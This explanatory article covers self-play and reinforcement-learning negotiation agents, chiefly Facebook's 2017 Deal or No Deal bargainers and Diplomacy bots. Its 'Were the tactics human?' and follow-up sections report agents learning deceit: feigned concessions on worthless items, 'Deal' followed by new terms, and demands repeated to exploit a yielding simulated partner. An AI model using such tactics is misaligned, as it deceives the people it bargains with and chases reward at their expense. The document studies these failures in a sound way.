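# Self-play negotiation and Diplomacy agents that departed from human norms

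## What is self-play, and why can it fail with human partners?

Self-play trains software agents, mostly for games, by having them play against copies of themselves. It needs no human opponents, so the amount of practice is limited only by the available computing power. Researchers have used it to build programs that play chess, Go and poker at superhuman level. It has worked less well in games where a player needs other people's cooperation.

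Researchers at Facebook AI Research ran into this difficulty in 2017. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained a program to bargain in written English over a handful of books, hats and balls. The program practised against a second program that imitated human bargainers. With that simulated partner, the version that bargained hardest reached a deal in 94.4% of conversations. With people, who had been led to expect a human on the other end, it reached one in 57.2%. A failed negotiation paid both sides nothing, and people often walked away anyway when the program kept repeating its demand. (Lewis and colleagues call the training self-play, although the practice partner was a frozen imitation of people and did not learn alongside the agent.)

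Bots trained by self-play had a related problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. They did well among copies of themselves but badly among other players.

### Policies, rewards and imitation

An agent's policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores the outcome, such as the value of the items a bargainer ends up with. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays many rounds, and after each one the training procedure raises the probability of actions that led to better-than-usual rewards. The resulting policy suits the partners the agent met during training but may not suit others.

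In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes past versions as well as current ones. In both cases, the opponents get stronger as the agent does, so the practice stays hard enough to be useful.

Behavioural cloning starts instead from a record of human play. Training adjusts a model to give high probability to whatever the human did next in each recorded situation, and it uses no reward. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) built such a model, DipNet, from more than 150,000 human games. On games held back from training, DipNet predicted 61.3% of the orders that people gave to individual units when given the player's actual earlier orders for that turn. It predicted a player's complete set of orders 23.5% of the time. An untrained network restricted to legal orders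 scored 6.6% and 4.2% on the same two measures.

A clone of this kind predicts people's moves fairly well but usually plays at a mediocre level. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that cloned models play worse than the humans they imitate in chess, Go and Diplomacy. Clones can also fail in situations that are rare in their training data. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained clones on people playing a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, and the clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other. The researchers had to add a rule that made a stuck clone take a random step.

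### What self-play guarantees

The case for self-play is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A minimax strategy gives a player the best result they can guarantee whatever the opponent does. If the game favours neither side, a player using this strategy does not lose in expectation to any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who picks each option with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows the policy.

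As Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) explain in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, when self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, meaning that it earns the most against them, so no player gains by changing only their own. They also note that in two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium strategy is a minimax strategy. Self-play that converges in these games therefore finds such strategies, and it makes no difference which equilibrium the training reached or whether the eventual opponent knows it.

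A strategy guaranteed to break even against everyone may still win less from a weak player than it could. The guarantee also applies only to the exact minimax strategy, which a trained network approximates. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play to train an agent called DORA for a two-player version of Diplomacy. Over 26 games against top human players, DORA averaged 78% of the score, after a statistical correction for chance. The same researchers then trained another program solely to beat DORA, and it won about 90% of the time. So an agent can play far above human level and still have serious weaknesses, though human opponents may rarely find them.

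### Why the guarantee lapses

Many games are not purely competitive. In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, and in a fully cooperative game they agree completely. In these games, a partner's mistakes can hurt the agent instead of helping it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the agent picks the branch that will bring it 3 points if the opponent replies well, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if the human replies well, but the human errs and they both get 1, the worst outcome on the tree. An agent that has only played with competent copies of itself has no practice at allowing for such mistakes.

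A deeper problem is that a game can have many equilibria, and a strategy from one may be useless against a partner playing another. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a simple example. Two players each choose *a* or *b*, and each receives 1 point if they match and nothing if they don't. One self-play run may settle on *a* and another on *b*, both with perfect scores, but an agent from the first run will score zero when paired with an agent from the second. Neither agent has learned anything false about the game, and training either for longer would not help.

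A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and following it helps only because others follow it too. Driving on the right is an example. Lerer and Peysakhovich reproduced this kind of convention in a simulation where ten agents with a limited field of view had to cross a grid to reach their goals. Separate training runs produced two incompatible conventions, with agents keeping to different sides of the road. Agents earned high rewards with the partners they had trained with and lower rewards with agents from a run that had settled on the other side. When training also included a small sample of behaviour from the group an agent would later join, the agent usually learned that group's convention.

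Language is the clearest example, and Bakhtin and colleagues use it in their 2022 paper. Suppose two copies of an agent can send each other arbitrary strings of symbols and earn rewards for cooperating. Any code earns the same reward as long as both copies use it in the same way, and English is only one of an enormous number of possible codes, most of which nobody has ever spoken. The training doesn't favour English, so an agent that starts from scratch will almost certainly learn something else. More computing power does not change this, because switching to English would not increase the reward. Lewis and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in the bargaining experiments. Both programs started out as imitations of people, but when both learned at once, their messages drifted away from human language.

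A third player causes problems even when the game remains zero-sum. MacQueen and Wright describe a game with two rivals and a bystander. Each rival can attack either the other rival or the bystander, and the bystander can relax or defend. In one case, a successful attack moves one point from the victim to the attacker. If the rivals attack each other, their attacks cancel out, the bystander can relax, and everyone gets zero. This is an equilibrium because a rival who attacks the bystander instead gains one point but loses one to the other rival, whose attack now succeeds. But if both rivals attack the bystander, the bystander loses two points. An equilibrium only ensures that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so it doesn't protect a player against two opponents who change together. This problem doesn't arise in a two-player game, where each player has only one opponent.

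MacQueen and Wright add that with several players, or with payoffs that are not strictly opposed, self-play may not even reach an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. The copies' choices can become correlated through their shared training history, a bit like those of drivers who all watch the same traffic light. A newcomer lacks that history, and the learned strategy may make little sense without it.

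Carroll and colleagues tested whether agents score worse with people only because people play worse than machines. In their kitchen game, two cooks must work together to fill pots with onions and deliver soup. Agents trained by self-play did very well with their own copies, but when paired with a model trained to imitate human play, they struggled to match even a plain behavioural clone in the same role. The researchers also trained an agent directly with the human model to see how well a good partner could do with it. That agent did much better, so the human model's weaker play explains only part of the drop. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, less strongly.

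Self-play can still succeed without the guarantee, and programs based on it have beaten professionals at six-player poker. MacQueen and Wright, whose own experiments used a much smaller poker game, argue that this works because the strategies self-play reaches in poker nearly decompose into separate two-player contests, with little to gain from teaming up. Some recent evidence also suggests that varied practice helps. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a self-play agent trained across many different kitchens in a cooking game learned to cooperate with unfamiliar people. The paper's own results are more mixed. In a task where two agents had to choose the same one of two goals and meet there, agents trained only on varied layouts coped with new layouts but did worse with new partners.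 When partner and layout were both new, they got about half the score of agents that had also trained with varied partners. Training on both kinds of variety also did best in the kitchen game, where 73 people tested a range of agents. Both tasks are purely cooperative, though, so the results are evidence about whether an agent can pick up a partner's habits, but not much about bargaining, where the partner also wants something at the agent's expense.

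### The rules of Deal or No Deal

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and have to divide it. Each player has private point values for the items, and the whole pool is always worth 10 points to each. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they cannot both get 10. The players exchange free-form written messages until one marks that they have a deal. Each then separately enters what they think was agreed, and if the entries conflict, both receive zero. After ten turns the players may also give up, in which case both receive zero.

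One pool in Lewis and colleagues' experiments held three books, three hats and a ball. The human valued each book at 2 points and each of the other items at 1, while the program valued each hat at 2 and each of the other items at 1. If the program takes the hats and the ball and the human takes the books, the program scores 7 and the human scores 6. The opposite division gives the program 3 and the human 4. The game is mixed-motive because both players have reason to find the first kind of deal, but each would still like a larger share.

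### The rules of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is played on a map of early twentieth-century Europe divided into 75 provinces. Seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey) compete for the 34 provinces that contain supply centres. Each begins with three or four centres and as many units, and the first to hold 18 centres wins. A power can build more units when it gains centres and must disband some when it loses them.

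On each turn, all players write an order for each of their units, then reveal the orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also convoy an army across water. Support matters most because a lone unit cannot normally dislodge another of equal strength, so an attack usually needs a second unit behind it. For example, an army in Marseille can support an army moving from Paris to Burgundy. The supporting unit may belong to a different player, so players need each other's help even though only one can win outright, and no rule obliges them to give the help they promised.

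Many games end in a draw. Researchers then often use sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player with $C_i$ centres receives

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

of a total score of 1. Suppose three powers survive with 16, 12 and 6 centres. The squares are 256, 144 and 36, which add up to 436, so the scores are about 58.7%, 33.0% and 8.3%. Shares proportional to centres would have been 47.1%, 35.3% and 17.6%, so squaring favours the leader. The scores always sum to 1, which makes the game as a whole zero-sum, while any two players can still gain together at the expense of the other five. Seven equally good players would average 1/7 each, or about 14.3%. Comparisons between bots often put one copy of one agent among six copies of another and check the lone agent's score against that figure.

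In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate between turns through private messages, which hobbyists call "press". In the public-press variant, everyone sees every message. No-press Diplomacy allows no messages, and most research before 2022 used this version because it removes the problem of language. Players can still communicate through their orders, as Paquette and colleagues describe: an unrequested support order can propose an alliance, aggressive positioning can declare war, and an attempt to convoy units to Switzerland can propose a draw. An outsider could not work out the Switzerland signal from the rules, because its meaning depends entirely on how other players read it.

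### Measuring distance from human play

Later Diplomacy agents trained under a penalty for departing from human play, and a penalty requires a measure of departure. The usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each action, take the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability and the human one, then average these logarithms, weighting each action by how often the agent takes it:

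$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

Here π is the agent's policy and τ the human one.

If a position has two options, and people support a neighbour 80% of the time and hold 20%, an agent with the same frequencies has a divergence of zero. For an agent that does each half the time, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. For one that reverses the human frequencies, it is about 0.83. The measure is especially sensitive to actions that people rarely take. If people held only 1% of the time, the half-and-half agent's divergence would be 1.61, and if they never held, it would be infinite. The measure is also not symmetric, so swapping the agent and the humans in the original half-and-half example gives 0.19 instead of 0.22.

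The calculation uses only the probabilities of actions. If one player supports a neighbour to honour a promise, and another does so equally often to set up a betrayal next year, the distance between them in that position is zero.

### Scoring well and respecting norms

A high score with people does not show that an agent respects their norms. Even very strong agents can lack conventions that people share. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) found this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from others. The most advanced agents in the comparison averaged 24.16 points, against 18.52 in a set of human games. The humans came from a community that teaches its conventions, and they regularly used hints that pointed to a card other than the one the hint touched. None of the agents had learned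 to make much use of such hints. Humans and agents played separately, so the scores do not show how they would have done together.

Unlike a mere convention, a fairness norm is a shared standard of acceptable division or conduct that people uphold even when they lose by doing so. The people who left Facebook's negotiator with nothing may have been upholding one, much as people do in the ultimatum game, where the recipient of a stingy offer can reject it and leave both sides with zero. An agent that only maximizes its score has a reason to follow a convention once it knows what the people around it do, because breaking the convention loses points. It has a reason to be fair only where people notice unfairness and are willing to punish it. A bargainer that always found the smallest offer a person would accept could score very well with people without sharing any of their standards, while one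 that split everything evenly might satisfy those standards but earn less.

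## What did the Deal or No Deal negotiators learn, and how did people react?

Lewis and colleagues first trained the negotiators to imitate people bargaining. To collect examples, they paired up workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and had them play the game. Each worker earned $0.15 per conversation, plus $0.05 for a maximum score. The workers produced 5,808 conversations covering 2,236 combinations of items and values. A typical conversation had six or seven turns of about eight words each.

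The workers, bargaining with each other, reached a deal in 80.1% of these conversations, so the programs' results should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%.

### Imitating the bargainers

Each conversation supplied two training examples, one from each player's side. A neural network took in that player's item values and learned to predict the conversation word by word, including the other player's words. Another part of the network used the finished conversation to predict how the players had divided the items. When bargaining, the program wrote messages by drawing words from the predicted probabilities, then used that part to enter the deal.

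The resulting imitation model was a behavioural clone, so it had learned without rewards. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. *Deal of No Deal?*, Lewis's slides for a talk about the project, shows it answering "I'll take everything" with "Sounds good to me!"

### Training for points

Reinforcement learning gave the program a reason to bargain harder. In each practice conversation, the learning agent received its score from the game, *r*. The training procedure then raised or lowered the probability of every word the agent had written, in proportion to

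$$\gamma^{T-t}(r-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average score in practice so far, *t* is the word's position in the conversation and *T* is the conversation's length. The factor γ was 0.95, which gives words near the end more of the credit or blame. If the average so far is 6 and the agent earns 8, its last word gets a credit of 2 and a word twenty places earlier gets about 0.7. If the conversation ends in failure, the same two words get −6 and about −2.2. The training therefore penalised failure quite heavily, but whether the agent learned to avoid it depended on how often its practice partner let a conversation fail.

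That partner was a copy of the imitation model, which the researchers kept fixed because the agents' language drifted away from human language when both sides learned. For the same reason, after every four reinforcement updates they gave the learning agent one supervised update, which trained it to imitate the human conversations. Training ran for 4,086 simulated conversations. Because only one side was learning, the agent sought the best response to an imitation of people, and any difference between the imitation and real people could distort what it learned.

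The researchers also gave some agents a planning method called dialogue rollouts. Before sending a message, the agent drafted 10 candidates. For each one, it simulated the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' lines, and calculated its final score each time. It weighted each score by the estimated probability of that final division, because mismatched entries score zero, and sent the candidate with the highest average.

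Lewis illustrates the method with a choice between accepting an offer and demanding three hats. In the simulated futures, accepting always brings 2 points. The demand brings 9 points if the partner agrees and 6 if the partner offers two hats instead, an average of 7.5, so the program makes the demand. Futures in which the partner walks away would count as zero and lower the average, but only if the simulation produces them.

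The four agents are the imitation model and a model trained by reinforcement learning, each used with and without rollouts for planning.

### The drift from English and the "secret language" story

Lewis and colleagues mention the drift only in passing, as their reason for freezing the partner, but it became the best-known part of the project in the summer of 2017. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), reprinted from *The Atlantic*, includes a transcript of two programs labelled Bob and Alice. Bob writes lines such as "i i can i i i everything else", and Alice repeatedly writes "balls have zero to me to me to me", followed by more repetitions of "to me".

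It is unclear how much these strings meant. In an interview quoted by Snopes, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said that repeating a word five times might mean wanting five copies of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, similarly reads one of Bob's lines as claiming three items and leaving the rest to Alice. A Facebook spokesperson told the *Atlantic* reporter that such conversations sometimes still ended in deals, which fits a working code. But in the transcript, Alice hardly changes position, whatever Bob writes. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, wrote that the strings strongly resembled what Google Translate produced when people fed it nonsense. He accepted calling them "language" in the loose sense of "machine language", but doubted that they had the word and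 sentence structure of a human language. A few deals are weak evidence of an efficient code, and neither Batra nor Kahn offers a test of what the repetitions did.

Newspapers and websites soon published more dramatic accounts. According to Kahn, the *Telegraph* reported that Facebook had shut down robots after they invented their own language. Quartz found a headline on the technology site BGR saying that engineers had panicked and pulled the plug, and counted dozens of similarly misleading articles.

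Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, told Snopes that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." In some early experiments, his team had rewarded the programs only for achieving their goal and not for using good English, so the programs began using words in ways that people wouldn't. The team wanted programs that could talk to people, so it stopped those experiments and changed the training. Lewis said that if this counted as shutting down AI, then researchers shut down AI every time they stop a job on a machine. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a post that Business Standard reported.

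The dates support them, because Facebook had already described the frozen partner, and the reason for it, when it announced the research in June. The headlines about an emergency shutdown came weeks later and concerned a routine correction the researchers had made before they published.

The story resurfaced in early 2026, when AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, appeared to discuss setting up private channels. Kahn argues that the resemblance is superficial. Facebook's programs drifted during training, whereas the Moltbook agents ran on language models that had finished training. The agents were probably reproducing the kind of things people write online and in science fiction. Batra suggested to Kahn that the models' training data probably also included coverage of Batra's 2017 experiment.

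The drift also has little to do with how people reacted to the negotiators, because the programs they met came from the corrected training and wrote ordinary English. Lewis and colleagues note that few of the human players seemed to realise they were talking to a machine. People therefore refused to deal for some reason other than strange language or a dislike of machines.

### Results against people

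The researchers tested all four agents on combinations of items and values kept out of the training data. Each agent bargained with the imitation model and with people from Mechanical Turk. The table gives the results with people. "Overall" averages count a failed conversation as zero, while "per deal" averages exclude failed conversations. The joint score is the sum of the two overall averages.

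| Agent | Agent's score, overall | Human's score, overall | Joint score | Deals reached | Agent's score per deal | Human's score per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 76.5% | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Imitation with rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 72.1% | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 57.2% | 8.0 | 7.1 |

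Reinforcement learning and rollouts together raised the agent's score per deal from 6.2 to 8.0 (top and bottom rows), but its overall score did not rise because fewer conversations ended in a deal. The overall score is roughly the score per deal multiplied by the share of conversations that end in a deal, which is about 4.7 for the imitation model (6.2 × 0.765) and 4.6 for the most heavily optimised agent (8.0 × 0.572). The people on the other side did worse, falling from 5.8 points to 4.2, so the joint score dropped from 10.5 to 8.8.

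The per-deal figures may overstate how well the hardest bargainer negotiated. They exclude every conversation that ended without a deal, and games that were difficult to settle probably ended that way more often. If so, part of the rise from 6.2 to 8.0 comes from excluding those games rather than from better bargaining.

The deals that did go through were more efficient, though. A division is Pareto optimal if neither player can gain without the other losing. This was true of 66.2% of the imitation model's deals with people, and 82.4% of those made by the agent with reinforcement learning and rollouts. People who reached a deal with that agent got 7.1 points on average, only half a point less than with the imitation model, so most of the human players' loss came from failing to reach a deal.

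With the simulated partner, the same agent scored 8.3 to the partner's 4.2, and almost every conversation ended in a deal. Its score was 3.7 points lower with human partners. If it had still earned 8.8 points per deal, as it did with the simulated partner, but reached deals only 57.2% of the time, as it did with people, it would have averaged about 5.0. Lost deals therefore explain about 3.3 points of the drop, and worse terms explain the other 0.4.

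Human players and the simulated partner both averaged 4.2 points against this agent. The simulated partner accepted almost any offer and averaged 4.5 points per deal, while people accepted only good deals and otherwise made no deal.

Across the four agents, harder bargaining raised the agreement rate with the simulated partner but lowered it with people. With the simulated partner, the rate was 87.9% for the imitation model and 94.4% for reinforcement learning with rollouts. With people, the same two agents reached agreement 76.5% and 57.2% of the time.

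Lewis and colleagues claim that their agents trained by reinforcement learning outperform the imitation model in negotiations with humans. These agents did score more per deal and did better relative to the human partner, a margin Lewis charts as rising from −1.1 to +0.4. But reinforcement learning lowered the number of points the agent earned, which the training tried to maximise, both with rollouts and without them. The imitation model with rollouts scored highest on that measure, at 5.2. The differences are small and the published results have no margins of error, so the ranking of the four agents is uncertain. The fall in agreement from 76.5% to 57.2% is much larger.

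Facebook's announcement similarly claimed that the best agent matched human negotiators because it got the better deal about as often as the worse one. The scores were close, at 4.6 to 4.2, but an agent can match its partner's score by lowering both, and this one reached deals far less often than pairs of people, who did so 80.1% of the time.

### Were the tactics human?

The researchers measured how closely each agent's language matched human language in two ways. The first was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts people's actual words better. It rose only slightly with reinforcement learning, from 5.47 to 5.86. The second was to rank 2,083 human messages by each agent's preferences and record the position of the message a person had actually sent. The average position was about 522 for the imitation model and 518 after reinforcement learning, but 844 and 860 for the two agents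 that planned using rollouts. Planning changed which messages the agent favoured far more than reinforcement learning did. Lewis and colleagues point out that this need not mean worse English, since an agent with a different strategy will choose different messages.

The agents that pursued reward tended to rephrase one demand turn after turn. In a conversation from Lewis's slides, the agent sent "I will take the balls and hat" four times. The person proposed other ways to split the items, asked whether the agent was reading the messages, and finally wrote "No deal".

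The program's persistence sometimes benefited both sides. In another game, the program valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the three balls at nothing, while the human valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The program asked for the book and hat. The human refused and offered to take only the book, which would have given the human 3 points and the program 4. The program repeated its request and the human accepted, so the human scored 6 and the program 10.

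People also hold out in negotiations. Lewis includes a conversation between two humans in which one makes a "final offer" and the other calls it unfair and demands an even split. Each threatens to leave the other with nothing, but then one gives way and they part on friendly terms. The program held out more than people did, but it seemed less human because its messages changed so little in response to what the other side wrote. The two people answered each other's complaints, whereas the program repeated the same sentence to someone who had just asked if it was reading.

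Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which an agent asked for an item it did not value and later gave it up as if making a concession. In their example, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. The agent first offered the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and offered the worthless books as well as the ball. The person agreed, and the agent scored 10 points to the person's 6.

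Lewis and colleagues describe this as learned deceit and stress that it is a complex skill, one that requires a guess about what the other side believes. Their evidence doesn't quite establish that. The program chose messages by their average simulated score, and asking for nearly everything before settling for less can score well without any representation of the partner's beliefs. The effect on the partner is the same either way, since the person sees an apparent concession. (The human in this example was not candid either. They turned down the ball on the grounds that it would give them nothing, although it was worth 2 points to them.)

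People clearly use this tactic. *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) studied a similar one in a laboratory negotiation. When both sides want the same outcome on an issue, a negotiator can pretend to want the opposite, then give way in return for a concession elsewhere. Participants did this in 28% of their negotiations. Lewis and colleagues say that the people in the Deal or No Deal data were more honest, so a deceptive message would have a low probability under the imitation model. Pursuing reward probably led the agents to use the tactic more often than those people did, but the researchers did not publish a count for either group.

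False concessions are also unlikely to have driven many people away, because item values were private and the human player usually could not tell a false concession from a real one. In the published example, the person took the deal.

The agent with reinforcement learning and rollouts often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then proposed something different, which frustrated the human players. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the habit came from a pattern in the human conversations. Messages that open with "I agree" mostly come at the end, and the other player rarely bargains further. Starting with those words would therefore make an offer look more likely to succeed in the agent's simulations.

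In the human conversations, however, the exchange ended after "I agree" because the speaker had accepted the other player's offer. The words don't have that effect when the speaker hasn't accepted anything. A person can reasonably open a counter-offer with a conditional yes, as when a player in Lewis's slides replies, "Ok, if I get both books too?" An unconditional "Deal" followed by new terms breaks the convention that the word signals acceptance, and of these tactics it is the hardest to describe as ordinary human bargaining done more often. The researchers treat it as a linguistic error, a failure to keep a message coherent from one sentence to the next.

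Some other behaviour that annoyed people may have been simple misunderstanding. In one conversation that Lewis classifies as poor tactics, a person offers to give up a book and keep the rest, and the program seems to confuse the two sides of the trade. The person explains twice more, starting the third explanation with "NO" six times.

### A partner that seldom walked away

Lewis and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement largely to the agents' aggressive bargaining. Conversations between people and the agent with reinforcement learning and rollouts averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model, and people were more likely to walk away. The 42.8% of conversations that ended without a deal include both walk-aways and cases where the two sides entered different deals by mistake, which the researchers do not count separately.

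They attribute the mismatch with training to the simulated partner, which did not capture people's readiness to leave with nothing. The imitation model usually gave in when a demand was repeated, so an agent that practised with it learned to repeat refused demands, which worked less well on people. The rollouts had the same weakness, because the model that generated the human player's lines had also started as an imitation. Planning further ahead with a poor forecast of the human's patience could only make the agent more confident in its demands.

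The imitation model rarely failed to reach agreement, although the human players had failed in about a fifth of the conversations it learned from. The way it chose its words may partly explain this. Lewis and colleagues observe that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so an acceptance will often be more probable than any particular counter-offer. When generating text, they also sharpened the probabilities, which in effect squares each one and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose people accept an offer 40% of the time, always with the word "deal", and otherwise reply in one of six ways, each with a probability of 10%. After squaring, "deal" has a weight of 0.16 and the six other replies have 0.01 each, so the model accepts about 73% of the time. These figures are invented, but sharpening does have this effect, which would make a simulated partner more agreeable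 than the people it copied.

The way the program ended a conversation may have contributed too. Lewis and colleagues write that the model picked its final entry from the possible divisions of the items, each of which gives every item to one player or the other, so it apparently had no way to enter "no deal". Facebook's announcement described this as a strength, saying that people sometimes walk away but the model negotiates until it succeeds. A simulated partner built this way can still fail by entering the wrong division, but it can't choose to walk away.

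It is harder to know why people left, because the researchers did not report asking them. Some may have been willing to lose points to punish a partner they thought unfair. However, workers in the original data collection received a flat payment and a bonus only for a maximal score. If the same terms applied in the tests, a person who walked away from a mediocre offer lost points but little or no money. Leaving also saved them the time of another round of the same demand. Lewis and colleagues did not try to separate these motives, and they left the problem of partners who walk away to future work.

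## Did later training methods produce negotiators that people would deal with?

Researchers who followed up the 2017 project made more progress on keeping an agent's English from degrading than on getting people to accept its terms. Pretrained language models later solved most of the language problem, but there is little evidence that training a language model to bargain hard gets it better deals from people.

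Lewis and colleagues had used one network to decide both what to demand and how to phrase it, so rewarding a successful demand also changed how the agent wrote. Several groups addressed this weakness in the earliest follow-ups by separating the two decisions.

### Choosing the offer before the words

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a negotiator with three parts. A parser uses hand-written rules to reduce each incoming message to a "coarse dialogue act", such as a proposal of $150. A manager picks the agent's next act. A generator then finds a suitable sentence from human conversations and fills in the price or items. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so it can make the agent's offers worse without affecting its grammar.

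The researchers tested the design on Deal or No Deal and on a new task in which a buyer and a seller haggle over an item listed on Craigslist, a classified-ads site. They trained some agents to maximise their own score and others to make the two players' scores equal. As in 2017, the agents practised against a fixed model trained to imitate people. For comparison, the researchers trained agents that wrote word by word, like the older ones, but without the rollouts or regular imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues had used.

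Workers on Mechanical Turk then bargained with the agents or with each other, and rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour. These are the results for Deal or No Deal:

| Agent | Agent's score | Human partner's score | Deals reached | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 5.5 | 5.3 | 78% | 4.6 |
| Imitation, words | 4.7 | 5.0 | 70% | 3.8 |
| Imitation, dialogue acts | 5.2 | 5.0 | 67% | 3.2 |
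| Imitation, dialogue acts with hand-written rules | 5.2 | 5.2 | 72% | 4.2 |
| Trained for own score, words | 2.9 | 1.8 | 33% | 1.7 |
| Trained for own score, dialogue acts | 3.3 | 2.3 | 38% | 2.8 |
| Trained for equal scores, words | 5.7 | 5.9 | 79% | 3.2 |
| Trained for equal scores, dialogue acts | 4.2 | 5.4 | 77% | 3.5 |

Among the agents trained for their own score, the new design raised the human-likeness rating from 1.7 to 2.8, but it barely changed how often people agreed to a deal. On the Craigslist task, the agent using dialogue acts reached a deal only 22% of the time, compared with 91% for pairs of people. He and colleagues report that it had learned to insist on its offer, which frustrated many people. Like Lewis and colleagues, they blame a practice partner that gave in more readily than people do.

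The Craigslist agent scored badly with people even on the reward it was trained to maximize. That reward was 1 for getting its target price, 0 for a price halfway between the two sides' targets and −1 for no deal. The agent got its target price when people agreed to a deal, averaging 1.00, but only 22% of its negotiations with people ended in one, so its overall average was about 0.22 × 1 − 0.78 = −0.56. The imitation model it started from averaged only 0.06 on completed deals but closed 84% of its negotiations, for an overall average of about −0.11.

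Changing the agent's goal helped much more than changing how it produced sentences. Both Deal or No Deal agents trained for equal scores reached agreement about as often as pairs of people did, and they scored higher than either agent trained to maximise its own score. The equal-score agent that used dialogue acts still finished 1.2 points behind its human partners on average. The agent with hand-written rules also did well. When the two sides disagreed, it gave up the item worth least to it relative to its estimate of the item's worth to its partner. People rated it the most human-like of the programs.

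### Letting the network learn its own plans

Dialogue acts have to be designed by hand for each task. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) instead uses a network to sort messages into 50 categories for each pool of items, based on what tended to happen next in the conversation. "I want the hat" and "I need the hat, you can have all the books and the balls" can fall into the same category because they propose the same deal. The agent first picks a category as a plan for its message, then writes a sentence to fit. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the choice of category.

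This nearly eliminated the repeated demands in conversations between programs. The new agent repeated a message in 1% of them, compared with 12% for an agent trained in the 2017 style. The plans also improved rollouts. Previously, many of the candidate messages could be paraphrases of one offer. Now the agent drew each candidate from a different category, so it had different options to compare.

Yarats and Lewis also ran 1,415 conversations on Mechanical Turk. The new agent averaged 5.42 points with people when trained only to imitate people, 6.26 after reinforcement learning and 7.45 with rollouts, compared with 6.64 for humans. People rated the agent's language between 3.55 and 3.68 out of 5, a little below the 3.85 they gave other people.

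These scores look much better than those from 2017, but the researchers published neither agreement rates nor the human partners' scores. They also didn't specify whether a failed conversation counted as zero, which made a large difference to the 2017 averages. Nor did they report a human test of reinforcement learning and rollouts together, the combination that had lost the most deals in 2017.

One misleading tactic also persisted, but only in agents that used rollouts. They sometimes proposed a new deal as if they were restating an agreement. Yarats and Lewis note that this worked against their models but would frustrate people.

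Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) developed the idea further in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*. Their agent describes each planned message with ten variables that can each take 20 values, giving about ten trillion combinations. These "latent actions" have no preset meanings, and the network learns to use them from human conversations. During reinforcement learning, the agent gets credit for one choice of plan per turn instead of for every word, and the part that turns plans into sentences stays fixed.

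With a simulated partner, the new latent-action agent averaged 7.27 points and reached a deal 87% of the time. An agent trained word by word did about equally well, with 7.61 points and an 86% deal rate. But the word-level agent used only five different responses across all the test games. It had learned to insist on the hat and ball several times, because the simulated partner would eventually yield. The latent-action agent used 202 different responses, including questions about the partner's preferences and a variety of offers.

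Zhao and colleagues take this variety as evidence that the agent discovered new strategies instead of exploiting a loophole. That may be true, but both agents were trained and scored against the same simulator, and no people took part. A simulator that eventually yields to five repeated sentences may also yield to 202 varied ones. The experiment shows that reward can increase without ruining the language, but not whether people would have accepted the deals.

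### Improving the practice partner

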